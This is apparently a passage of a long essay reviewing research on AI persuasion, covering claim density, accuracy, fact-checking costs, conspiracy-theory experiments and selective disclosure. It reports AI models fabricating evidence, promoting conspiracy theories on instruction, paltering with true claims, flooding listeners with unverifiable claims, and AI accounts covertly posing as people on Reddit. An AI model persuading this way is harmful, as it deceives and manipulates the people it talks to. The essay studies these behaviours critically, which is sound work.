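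By the follow-up survey in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effects had also shrunk substantially. When the fourth group received a new £1 bonus, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on giving. They hadn't preregistered this follow-up, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who don't. But since the AI's remaining effect was so small, its lead over the humans must have been small too. Nobody yet knows whether a second and third conversation would restore that lead.

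### Earlier comparisons found something closer to a draw

Huang and Wang's 2023 meta-analysis, *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants and found AI about as persuasive as people overall. Its AI agents included virtual assistants and robot journalists, so it is weak evidence about current chatbots. Later experiments tested language models. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports that AI-written messages on policies such as an assault weapon ban moved Americans about as much as messages by laypeople did, but leaves open whether professional campaigners would do better. Some evidence suggests that AI has an advantage in conversation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, GPT-4 with personal data about the participant was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the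 time when the two weren't equally persuasive.

The most careful summary of this period is by Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*. They found only seven studies that compared language models directly with human persuaders and reported enough data, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons. To combine them they used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The result was

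*g* = 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093).

If people's ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, AI's average advantage would be half a point, which makes AI and humans about equally persuasive on average.

The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues doesn't contradict the 2026 experiments, because most of the conditions differ. They stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and the models in those studies run from GPT-3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single message instead of a conversation. The results also varied a great deal, and about three quarters of that variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. When they analyzed model, topic and format together, conversations were more persuasive than single messages by about half a standard deviation, which would help explain the later results. I would not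 rely on that figure, and neither do they, because the analysis fits five factors to 12 data points and also implies that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4.

A newer result is harder to attribute to old models. *This House Debates AI* (2026) describes Oxford-style debates between a language model and human experts. Five people judged each debate without knowing who the debaters were. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of 21. Judges generally scored it higher for clarity and confidence, but no higher for convincingness or evidence. In a debate, an opponent answers every speech and the audience hears both sides. Listeners in the private chats heard only one side, which may largely explain why AI led by so much more there.

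### From paid listeners to voters

Several writers accept the experiments but doubt that they show much about influence in the real world. Tadepalli calls them "easy-mode persuasion". The participants have already agreed to pay attention, while a campaign's chatbot has to get people's attention first. People willing to spend 15 minutes on a stranger's political views for money also may not hold their own opinions very strongly.

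CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns in the 2026 American midterms used chatbots to text voters, and that these can hold thousands of conversations in a day. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes an industry divided over whether the chatbots were revolutionary or just another way to annoy people. Tadepalli adds that in the campaign with the 1.7% response rate, 10% to 20% of those who responded stayed engaged for an hour or more. So of every 10,000 voters texted, about 170 replied and perhaps 17 to 34 stayed that long. Even if all 170 had moved by the full 12.9 points, the average across the 10,000 would have shifted by about 0.2 points.

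Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional means, including the cost of reaching people. The saving is useful, but much smaller than the low price of generating text would suggest. Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, thinks getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them.

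Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, and the polls then underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But an advertisement isn't a conversation, and a polling error of that size has many possible causes. Tadepalli also points to covert influence operations that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on them described five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Their failure to find an audience is little evidence of whether they would have persuaded one.

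Linch (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought. Linch grades persuaders as median human, median professional, peak human or superhuman, and puts AI somewhere between the first two. Linch defines persuasion very broadly, including deception, building relationships and starting ideologies, and gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. Linch also objects that giving away part of a £1 bonus may not predict how people treat real donations. These points are reasonable, but Linch is grading a different ability. An AI could be mediocre at starting ideologies and still argue for a congestion charge in a text chat better than any human.

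Linch also gives a reason to think that laboratories understate what AI can do. When OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's arguments against those on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, the model scored at about the 78th percentile. Researchers in Zurich later ran GPT-4o secretly on the forum itself, where it reached the 98th percentile of users. The two scores measure different things, though, and the Zurich accounts lied freely about who they were, in one case posing as a trauma counsellor, so their success is poor evidence of how well AI argues.

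The sceptics are probably right about campaigns for now. But their argument is about persuaders who must find listeners, and it applies much less to an assistant that people open themselves, several times a day, to ask about something else. It also doesn't apply to the resident, who was one of the few to open the chat. Whether the AI treated her fairly doesn't depend on how many of her neighbours ignored it.

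### Whether "superhuman" is the right word

Writers on AI use "superhuman" loosely. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, had already credited AI with "human-level or even superhuman persuasiveness" when the humans in such comparisons were often laypeople. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the 2026 experiments as "superpersuasion" in his newsletter Import AI (2026). Hackenburg, the lead researcher, had previewed them that March in a Cambridge talk titled *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion? The Science of Superhuman Persuasion* (2026).

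The paper's claim has become more cautious. The June version called AI more capable than "the most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit". The revised version limits the claim to text-based conversation and to "the expert humans we tested", and the new title ends with "in text-based dialogue". The change is fair because these were written chats between strangers. A candidate whom voters already trust, or a friend talking in person, might do much better than a debater at a keyboard. The software also disabled pasting and stopped the humans from typing while they waited for a reply, so they had to write every message from scratch. These restrictions kept AI-written text out of the humans' messages, but they may have slowed the debaters, who lost to the AI on speed.

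Whether the AI's lead counts as superhuman depends on which conditions have to be the same for both sides. AI beat everyone the researchers could find when both sides had the same chat window and the same 15 minutes, but it tied with the best of them when both wrote the same number of words at the same pace. A chess computer is called superhuman even though it examines millions of positions while its opponent examines a few dozen. By that standard, the AI in these chats was superhuman at persuading strangers by text.

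A chess computer shows its opponent only one move however much it calculates, but an AI persuader gives the listener its extra output, in replies more than five times as long as a debater's. In Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg draws on the slowed-down experiment to describe human speed and message length as a concrete limit that AI companies and regulators could impose. This limit would not make the AI's claims any truer, but the listener would have about a third as many to check.

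## More claims than a listener can check

Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. "Pollution in the zone fell 22%" counts as one, because someone could look it up, but "the charge is fair" does not. The unrestricted AI in the 2026 experiments made about 37 such claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or about one every 23 seconds, including the time the listener spent reading and typing.

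### Telling a model to use facts

The main evidence that volume persuades comes from the 2025 study of 19 models, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science*. British adults took part 76,977 times. Some came back, so they were 42,357 different people. Those in the persuasion groups discussed one of 707 political positions with a model, for nine minutes on average. For each conversation, the software picked one of eight instructions at random:

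- **Information:** present plenty of facts and evidence.
- **Deep canvassing:** draw out the person's views and listen before arguing.
- **Storytelling:** share personal experiences and build a narrative.
- **Norms:** show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones.
- **Moral reframing:** connect the position to the person's core moral values.
- **Debate:** combine rhetorical devices found in British parliamentary debates.
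- **Mega:** choose freely among all of the above.
- **None:** simply be as persuasive as possible.

The information instruction was 27% more persuasive than the bare request to be persuasive, a gain of 2.29 points. The next best strategy gained 1.37 points. Deep canvassing and moral reframing, which both come from research on how people change each other's minds, did worse than the bare request. They might still work better for human persuaders, since people may find an AI's listening less sincere.

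The researchers then had GPT-4o count the claims in more than 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (0.87). Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, by 0.30 points per extra claim (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38).

The estimate of 0.30 points per claim may partly reflect tone and structure. Random assignment rules out the possibility that persuadable people happened to get the factual models, but an instruction to use facts may change how a model writes as well as how many claims it makes. The rate also doesn't seem to hold for long conversations. In the 2026 experiments, the unrestricted AI made about 25 more claims than the slowed one, so a rate of 0.30 would predict a difference of 7.5 points. The actual difference was 4.2 points, or about 0.17 per claim. The comparison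 is rough because the two studies used different models and counted claims differently, but it suggests that later claims add less than early ones.

Waldron reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) that, in a related experiment, a model became far less persuasive in conversations about presidential candidates when researchers stopped it from using facts.

Newer models may need less encouragement to make many claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the 2025 study's persuasion prompt on 60 of that study's issues and found 2.01 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 for the earlier models. The newer model is the most likely reason, although the comparison wasn't controlled. The median conversation still contained only seven claims, so 37 reflects a conversation in which the operator asks the AI for facts and the listener stays for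 a while.

### Why accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose

An AI fact-checker with web search rated 81% of the claims the models made to people in 2025 as accurate, and its scores correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the conditions that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given the information instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

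With the information instruction, this model made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. A listener therefore heard roughly twice as many true claims and at least four times as many false ones. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell similarly, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. In the conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, the AI made about 22 claims, and roughly 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

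Hackenburg and colleagues found more evidence that the falsehoods were a by-product than that they caused the persuasion. When they told one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it was no more persuasive (the estimate was 0.7 points lower, within the range of chance). Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims.

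The fabrication test is weak evidence by itself, because the model became only 2.5 points less accurate, too small a change to show much about the effect of lying. The comparison across conditions is more informative, and the 2026 experiments are consistent with it. In those experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. A false claim seems to persuade about as well as a true one.

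Waldron reports that David Rand, a senior author of the 2025 study, suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of accurate ones and starts making them up. If he is right, a model with better sources could make just as many claims, all of them true, and be just as persuasive.

### Three explanations of why more claims persuade more

In their 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible explanations and say that their data can't separate them. Each claim may add a little, so that the resident with the congestion charge moves further after 37 reasons than after 12 because she has heard more reasons. Or a longer list may be more likely to include the one claim that matters to her. If each claim had a 5% chance of being that one, then the chance that at least one of *n* claims succeeds would be

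1 − (1 − 0.05)^*n*,

which is 46% for 12 claims and 85% for 37. The last possibility is that she doesn't weigh the claims individually at all, and treats their number as a sign that the case is strong.

An experiment could test why long lists of claims persuade by varying the number and quality of the claims while holding the length and pace of the conversation fixed. If listeners mainly treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, then 12 good claims padded with 25 trivial ones should persuade almost as well as 37 good ones. Telling listeners beforehand that the AI could produce an equally long list for the other side should also shrink the effect. If a single claim accounts for most of the effect, listeners should be able to name it afterwards, and hearing it alone should persuade them nearly as much. If the effects of the claims add up, persuasion should grow with the number of claims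 that people understood and remember.

The existing evidence is only suggestive. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words, so people were probably not just impressed by length. Beliefs adopted without much thought tend to fade faster, yet in the 2026 follow-up the AI's effect had kept 14% of its original size, compared with 5% for the human persuaders' effect. That is slight evidence against the idea that the AI's listeners were relying on the length of the list. There is also evidence against the single-claim explanation, because giving models personal details about the listener barely helped in 2025. But details such as age and party may not be enough to predict which fact will persuade someone.

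### Why refuting costs more than asserting

Someone who doubts a claim usually has to do more work than the person who made it. In January 2013, the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini proposed that refuting bullshit takes roughly ten times as much energy as producing it, according to *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), a post on a statistics blog. He proposed this after reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and then watching Silvio Berlusconi and a journalist attack each other on a talk show.

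Debaters call one tactic that exploits this the "Gish gallop", after Duane Gish, an American creationist who raised so many points in timed debates that his opponents could answer only a few. The resident is in the same position as those opponents when she talks to an AI that makes 37 claims, except that she isn't an expert and has no audience to tell about the trick. But a gallop normally consists of weak points, and the AI's points might all be good.

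An AI can write in one line that sales tax receipts in New York rose more than 6% after the charge began. To check that claim properly, the resident would have to find the source, see which area and months it covers, compare the rise with inflation and with places that have no charge, and decide whether the charge caused the difference. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) lists similar steps for checking a scientific paper, including recovering assumptions that the author never stated. It adds that the author does the work of constructing an argument once, while every reader who verifies it has to repeat the work of checking.

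Private conversations make this worse. One journalist can check a campaign leaflet for a whole city because everyone gets the same text. A chatbot may choose different claims for each resident, so checking the claims made to one resident may not help the others.

Brandolini's law is a rule of thumb, and *Brandolini's Law*, a newsletter article about it, concedes that it is sometimes wrong. But a recent measurement comes close to Brandolini's guess. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked seven AI models for 5,880 false or misleading articles on 60 topics, and used an AI agent with web search to check them. Writing an article cost 1.45 cents on average and checking it cost 17.86 cents, or 12.4 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Most of that range came from the price of writing, since checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever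 model had written the article. The agent also failed to settle some claims, which would have required an expert or data that isn't public.

These figures measure the price of using machines, not a listener's effort, and the articles were deliberately false. They also show that checking by machine is cheap in absolute terms. *DEFAME* (2024) describes an automated fact-checker that costs $0.13 per claim, whereas a professional takes about a working day to debunk one claim and write an article about it. The automated checks are not as good as the professional's, but checking all 37 claims would cost under $5, so money needn't stop the resident. She could give the transcript to a second AI, but she would then have to trust that one.

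### The checking arithmetic

If the resident spends two minutes checking each of the 37 claims herself, she will need 74 minutes after a 14-minute conversation.

Two minutes is probably optimistic. Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, watched 22 people with university degrees check an article about the film industry. On average, they reached six verdicts in 24 minutes, or about four minutes each, although that includes the time they spent reading the article and thinking aloud. They were also given the underlying dataset, a chart builder and two AI tools, whereas the resident would have to find her own data first.

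| Conversation | Claims | Minutes at 2 per check | Minutes at 4 per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debater after coaching | about 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Median chat in the 2026 transparency study | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| AI slowed to a debater's pace | about 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Most persuasive AI conditions in 2025 | about 22 | 44 | 88 |
| Unrestricted AI in 2026 | about 37 | 74 | 148 |

If each claim takes two minutes to check, a listener could check everything a debater told her in less time than the conversation took. Checking everything the unrestricted AI told her would take five to ten times as long as the conversation, which few people would do for a local traffic policy.

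She could check a sample instead. The preprint of the 2025 study put the share of inaccurate claims in the most persuasive conditions at 29.7% (the published version has 30.0%). If that share of the AI's claims is false and she picks five at random, the chance that she finds at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − 0.297)^5 ≈ 83%.

That is a good result for ten minutes' work, but it depends heavily on the AI being that inaccurate. If 10% of the claims were false, five checks would find at least one false claim only 41% of the time.

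The formula also assumes that she recognises a false claim when she checks it. The people in the film study judged 42 of 45 true claims correctly but only 15 of 29 misleading ones, and they were confident throughout. Most of the errors concerned one claim, that audiences everywhere prefer serious stories, which was inferred from the true fact that dramas have the highest average rating. If the resident recognised false claims at the same rate, her chance of catching at least one in five checks would fall from 83% to about 57%. She might do better with a plainly wrong number than with a misleading inference, so her real chance could be somewhere in between.

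If she does find a false claim, she learns that the AI is unreliable and has good reason to stop relying on the other 32 claims. She doesn't learn which of them are false, though nine or ten probably are. She also doesn't learn that the charge is a bad idea, since people can defend a sound policy with some bad figures.

Even if all five claims turn out to be true, many of the others could be false, because a persuader whose claims were 45% false would pass five random checks about one time in 20. To be 95% confident that fewer than 10% were false, she would have to check 29 random claims without finding an error, which would take about an hour at two minutes each.

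Checking the AI's claims doesn't reveal what it left out. The campaign's AI could tell her 37 true things about the charge without mentioning that the MTA's early results rest on uneven data, and she would find all 37 accurate when she checked them. Rand also says in Waldron's article that arguments built on accurate claims can mislead by omission. To discover an omission, she needs to already know something about the subject or hear from someone on the other side.

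### A flood of true claims

Suppose all 37 claims are true and relevant. That may soon be realistic, since some models in the 2026 experiments were already more accurate than the human persuaders. It isn't obvious that the resident would have a complaint.

The resident would know more about the charge than she did before. A textbook contains far more claims than any student checks, and nobody thinks its length wrongs students. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion could leave citizens better informed, especially if it replaced political messages that are themselves selective or misleading. Protecting the resident from too many true reasons would also treat her rather like David treated Rebecca when he decided that she couldn't follow his arguments about vaccines.

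The comparison with textbooks fails in two ways. Teachers, reviewers and rival authors all read the same textbook, so a student who checks nothing still benefits from their checking, but nobody else reads the resident's chat. Textbook authors also aren't usually selecting facts to win the student over to one side, whereas the campaign's AI may have chosen its 37 facts from hundreds. If the opposing campaign's AI could find 37 true facts against the charge, the length of the list mostly reflects how fast an AI can write and is no evidence about which side is right.

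Whether the flood wrongs her therefore depends a lot on how it persuades her. If she understands each claim and each one moves her a little, she is responding to reasons, and her only complaint is that they were one-sided. An AI that has declared itself an advocate can answer that complaint fairly well. If the length of the list persuades her, she isn't recognising the reasons as reasons, so by Mitchell and Douglas's definition the AI hasn't persuaded her by argument, even though it offered only arguments.

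The case in which a single claim persuades her lies somewhere in the middle. She responds to a real reason, but it is the one that appealed to her most out of 37, and it may not be the most important. She might be impressed by the 51% improvement in rush-hour crossing times when the 4% rise in speeds inside the zone is more relevant to the journey she makes. The longer the list, the more likely it is to contain something that impresses her more than it should.

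Another problem doesn't depend on any of these explanations. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to work out what matters most. To decide about the charge, a person has to weigh cleaner air against the cost to commuters, and she can do this with four considerations in a way she can't with 37. The 2026 experiments measured whether listeners felt they had learned a lot, not whether they could put what they had learned in order of importance.

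### Limits on length

A limit on length is the most obvious remedy, and courts already impose page and time limits on lawyers. Holding the AI to a debater's speed and message length removed its lead over the debaters. By the arithmetic above, the same limit would cut the resident's checking time from 74 minutes to 24, which is still longer than the conversation.

A word limit has drawbacks. An AI with only 50 words per reply could say it had no room for an awkward fact, an excuse Breakey allows a speaker with five minutes. Because it would still be trying to persuade the listener, it would probably cut the caveats first. A campaign could get around the limit by holding three short conversations instead of one. The limit would also make little sense for a general assistant when someone has asked for a detailed explanation.

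It might be better to limit how many claims the AI volunteers. A declared advocate could name the four claims its case mainly depends on, give a source for each, and provide the rest only if the listener asks. The resident could check four claims in 8 to 16 minutes. The AI could still answer her questions at length, but it would no longer gain anything by volunteering 30 more facts. It would also have to commit to an order of importance, which she could then dispute.

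A campaign could also publish, in advance, every factual claim that its chatbot is allowed to make. One newspaper could then check the list for the whole city, and opponents could point out what was missing. That would address the two problems that the resident can't solve by herself, the work of checking claims and the omissions. It would be harder to apply to a chatbot that composes its answers freely, because someone would have to compare its conversations with the list. An auditor could at least use software to count claims and see whether a chatbot was keeping to its limit, since GPT-4o's counts closely matched the professionals' in 2025.

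## Whether argument favours truth when an AI argues for falsehoods

Publishing a chatbot's claims so that its opponents can attack them relies on an old hope that truth does better than falsehood in open argument. In *Areopagitica* (1644), his pamphlet against the licensing of books, John Milton asked who had ever known truth to lose to falsehood in a free and open encounter. John Stuart Mill was more cautious in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought it sentimental to believe that truth has an inborn power to survive persecution. Its advantage, he thought, is that even if a true opinion is suppressed several times, people will rediscover it over the centuries. He also thought that people who know only their own side of a case know little even of that.

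A fifteen-minute chat leaves no time for rediscovery. True claims do better there only if they have better arguments than false ones and the listener notices that those arguments are better. The persuader then has a truth advantage, meaning that it succeeds more when arguing for true claims than for false ones. Without that advantage, the listener's being convinced is no evidence that the claim is true.

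A very capable AI might weaken both conditions. It can argue for a falsehood better than most people who believe it, and can do so before the listener has compared the argument with anything else. But it can also argue for the truth better than most people do, so only experiments can show which effect is larger.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The most direct test is four experiments on conspiracy theories, with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, such as that the moon landings were a hoax or that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job. They described it in their own words and rated how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave ratings between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each of them to an AI that argued either for the theory or against it. The typical chat lasted five to ten minutes, and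 participants knew they were talking to an AI.

The first three experiments, with 2,724 of these people, used OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the model was free to invent evidence, it raised belief in a conspiracy theory by an average of 13.7 points by arguing for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points by arguing against it. The first experiment used a version that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to refuse as few requests as possible. The second used the standard version, with OpenAI's safety training intact, which promoted conspiracy theories nearly as well.

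These are before-and-after changes without a control group, so they aren't comparable with the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, and the small gap between 13.7 and 12.1 is hard to interpret. If people's ratings would have drifted up by 0.8 points anyway, the two effects would be the same size. On average, the experiments show no clear advantage for either truth or falsehood.

Participants also rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information, and found it more collaborative. Their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. Perhaps it contradicted them less, since they had opened the chat by describing a theory they half believed. Someone who judged the two AIs by how the conversation felt would have tended to choose the misleading one.

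Truth did better in other respects. The AI that argued against the theories produced very large changes of mind more often than the AI that argued for them. The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. Everyone who had heard the false case later learned that the AI might have made things up, then talked to a new AI that rebutted the first one's false claims one by one. On average, they ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. However, the correcting AI had the full transcript and the first AI's instructions, and the correction came within minutes. The resident could hand over her own transcript, but she would first have to suspect that something was wrong with it.

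A newer experiment on a different kind of question, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), also found little advantage for the truth. The advantage appeared only among people who were already very confident in their answers.

### An AI that may use only true claims

In the third conspiracy experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its power to promote conspiracy theories fell sharply, to 4.8 points, while its power to debunk them stayed the same. Argument therefore favoured truth when the AI was told to argue truthfully.

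Part of the fall came from the 14.8% of chats in which the AI was told to promote the theory but didn't really try. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out accurate information, and belief in those chats dropped by 14.4 points. The arithmetic implies that where the AI did argue for the theory, it still raised belief by about 8 points. The researchers put this at 64% of the standard model's effect. When they compared similar chats, the truthful promoter trailed the truthful debunker by only 3.1 points, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 6.1.

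Banning false claims helped a good deal, though much of the benefit came from the model refusing to do what its operator asked. When it complied, it could still mislead people. This fits the fact-checks of the other experiments, in which most of the AI's claims in favour of conspiracy theories were accurate. Even in the quarter of chats with the most accurate claims, the two less restricted versions of GPT-4o raised belief by about 11 points.

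Paltering means actively misleading people with true statements. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) distinguish it from lying by omission, which is passively failing to mention something relevant, and from lying by commission, which uses false statements.

For example, an AI could truthfully tell someone that in the Apollo photographs the American flag looks rippled and no stars are visible in the lunar sky, and that NASA can't find its original tapes of the first moonwalk. The AI would leave out that a rod along the top held the flag out, that the cameras' exposure was set for a brightly lit surface, and that good recordings of the broadcast survive. A fact-checker who checked each claim separately would find no errors, but the listener may still conclude that the landings were faked, even if the AI never says so.

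Paltering is worse than what Breakey calls rational manipulation, in which the persuader withholds facts to protect a conclusion she sincerely believes. A general assistant might palter to the resident even when nobody has told it to take a side. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of language models' indifference to truth, found that training on human feedback, a standard way of making models more helpful, made paltering more frequent and more harmful. Prompting models to reason step by step also increased it.

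### Models that refuse to argue for falsehoods

The fourth conspiracy experiment compared four of the strongest models available at the time. They all had their normal safety settings, and their instructions explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. Three of them mostly did as they were told:

| Model | Argued for the theory when told to | False claims when told to argue for it | Change in belief, told to argue for | Change in belief, told to argue against |
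|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 | −25.3 |

The proportion of false claims was about half as high for Claude as for the other two models, and Claude raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this result is consistent with the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that a claim's accuracy barely affects how persuasive it is.

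GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued for the theory in only 21.4% of the chats in which it was told to. It refused in 15.6% and argued against the theory in 62.5%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and the people it was supposed to convince ended up believing the theory 14 points less.

The truth advantage here came entirely from the persuader. The listeners were no better at telling good arguments from bad, but GPT-5.2 mostly wouldn't make the bad ones. This is encouraging, because developers can change a model more easily than they can change its listeners. But an operator who wants to promote a falsehood can choose another model, or retrain one as the researchers did in the first experiment. Such refusals also help only on questions the model can answer correctly. GPT-5.2 can correctly say that the moon landings happened, but nobody yet knows how much a charge would cut traffic in the resident's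 city, so a model would have no firm basis for refusing to argue either way.

The experiment also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the chat, and to say how likely they were to share it. After people talked to an AI that argued against the theory, the share who would publicly support it fell by about 24 percentage points, and the share who would publicly oppose it rose by about 22. AIs that promoted the theory had much less effect on posting. Claude produced the largest increase in public support, which was 8.8 points and not statistically clear, even though it had moved private belief by more than 23 points.

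The researchers see this as good news, because false beliefs may spread less than true ones. They suggest people take more care over what they say in public, where passing on a falsehood can damage their reputation. But Mill's argument depended on people stating false opinions so that others could answer them. Someone who comes to believe a falsehood in a private chat and never mentions it won't hear anyone's reply to it.

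### Instructions to be factual, by candidate

Operators who want an accurate chatbot can still fail to get one. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Rand and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in the 2024 American presidential election (Kamala Harris and Donald Trump) and the 2025 national elections in Canada (Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre) and Poland (Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki). According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the study, the chatbots were instructed to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

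The effects on voters who initially favoured the other side varied widely. Waldron reports that among about 2,300 Americans, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while a pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants, the shift was about 10 points. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the study, add that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

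The researchers used an AI model to fact-check thousands of the chatbots' statements and found that most were accurate. But in all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones. Because the AI model may have shared the chatbots' biases, the researchers tested it against professional fact-checkers. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people gave the same overall result as the model.

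Gordon Pennycook, one of the study's senior authors, links the difference to earlier research that found right-wing social media users shared more inaccuracies than left-wing users. Models learn from what people write, so they may reproduce the errors in each side's arguments. Vargiu and Nai similarly suspect that AI persuasion exploits imbalances in what models "know", and they stress that the chatbots were instructed to stay truthful.

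The American result doesn't show that argument favours truth. The less accurate chatbot moved its opponents less, but whom to vote for isn't a true or false question, and opinions about Trump may have been harder to change. The study is better evidence that instructing a model to be honest doesn't ensure that it is accurate. Two campaigns could buy the same model, instruct it to be honest in the same way and still send voters different amounts of misinformation, without either campaign or any voter noticing.

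### Ten findings chosen from a hundred

Accurate claims can mislead badly even when the listener reasons perfectly about each one. Suppose 100 independent findings bear on whether a congestion charge would damage local shops. Forty support the claim that it would, and 60 oppose it. Each supporting finding doubles the odds that the claim is true, and each opposing one halves them.

A listener who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1. If she hears all 100 findings, her odds become

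2^40 / 2^60 = 1 / 2^20,

or about one in a million. If an AI tells her only ten of the favourable findings, her odds become 2^10 to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and she is 99.9% sure of the same claim. At the rate of the unrestricted AI in the 2026 experiments, ten findings would take it about four minutes.

The AI can look balanced and be just as convincing if it mentions five opposing findings and adds five more favourable ones, because fifteen favourable findings and five opposing ones also give odds of 1,024 to 1. A human canvasser might not know five more favourable findings, but an AI usually will.

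Real findings are rarely independent. Several of the figures on New York's charge come from the same MTA report. Real listeners also change their minds much less than this calculation implies, as the conspiracy experiments show. But the calculation shows the listener's mistake of treating the ten findings as a random sample. If she knew that the AI was choosing them, she should ask how likely it was to find ten favourable ones if the claim were false.

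That depends on how many findings exist. If a favourable finding doubles the odds, findings must favour a true claim twice as often as a false one. Suppose that two thirds of findings favour a claim when it is true and one third when it is false. An AI that can always show ten favourable findings when at least ten exist tells the listener only that there are at least ten. Starting from 50%, she should then believe the claim with probability

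P(at least 10 favour it, if true) / [P(at least 10 favour it, if true) + P(at least 10 favour it, if false)].

| Findings that exist | How sure she should be after hearing ten favourable ones |
|---|---|
| 12 | 99.7% |
| 20 | 91% |
| 30 | 64% |
| 100 | 50% |

If only 12 findings exist, the AI could hardly have found ten in favour of a false claim, so it barely matters that it chose which ones to show the resident. If 100 exist, about 33 will favour the claim even if it is false, so the AI would have found ten either way and she learns nothing from seeing them. She doesn't know whether the research on congestion charges is closer to 12 findings or to 100.

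### What a sceptical listener can infer

Economists have studied how far a listener can protect herself by being suspicious of what a persuader leaves out. Suppose flats have energy ratings from A to G, and landlords can hide their certificates but can't forge them. Landlords with an A will show theirs. Tenants will then assume that a flat without a certificate is a B at best, so landlords with a B will show theirs too, and so on down the scale. Eventually tenants will assume that any flat without a certificate is a G, so they learn every flat's rating even though nobody has forced the landlords to disclose it.

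Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out when such reasoning protects people who rely on an interested party for information. A single persuader may be enough if the listener is strategically sophisticated and knows which facts are relevant and what the persuader wants. If she lacks that sophistication or knowledge, even several competing persuaders are not generally enough, but persuaders whose interests are sufficiently opposed can reduce or remove her need for either.

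The campaign's AI told the resident its goal, so she can make limited use of the tenants' reasoning. If she asks what happened to shops in the months after the charge began and the AI changes the subject, she can assume that the answer is awkward for the campaign. This inference is stronger with an AI than with a human canvasser, who might not know the answer.

But she can learn from the AI's silence only if she asks the right question. Tenants know that every flat has an energy rating, whereas the resident has no list of the facts that the AI ought to mention. The reasoning also assumes that persuaders can withhold facts but can't invent them, yet the AIs in the conspiracy experiments invented many.

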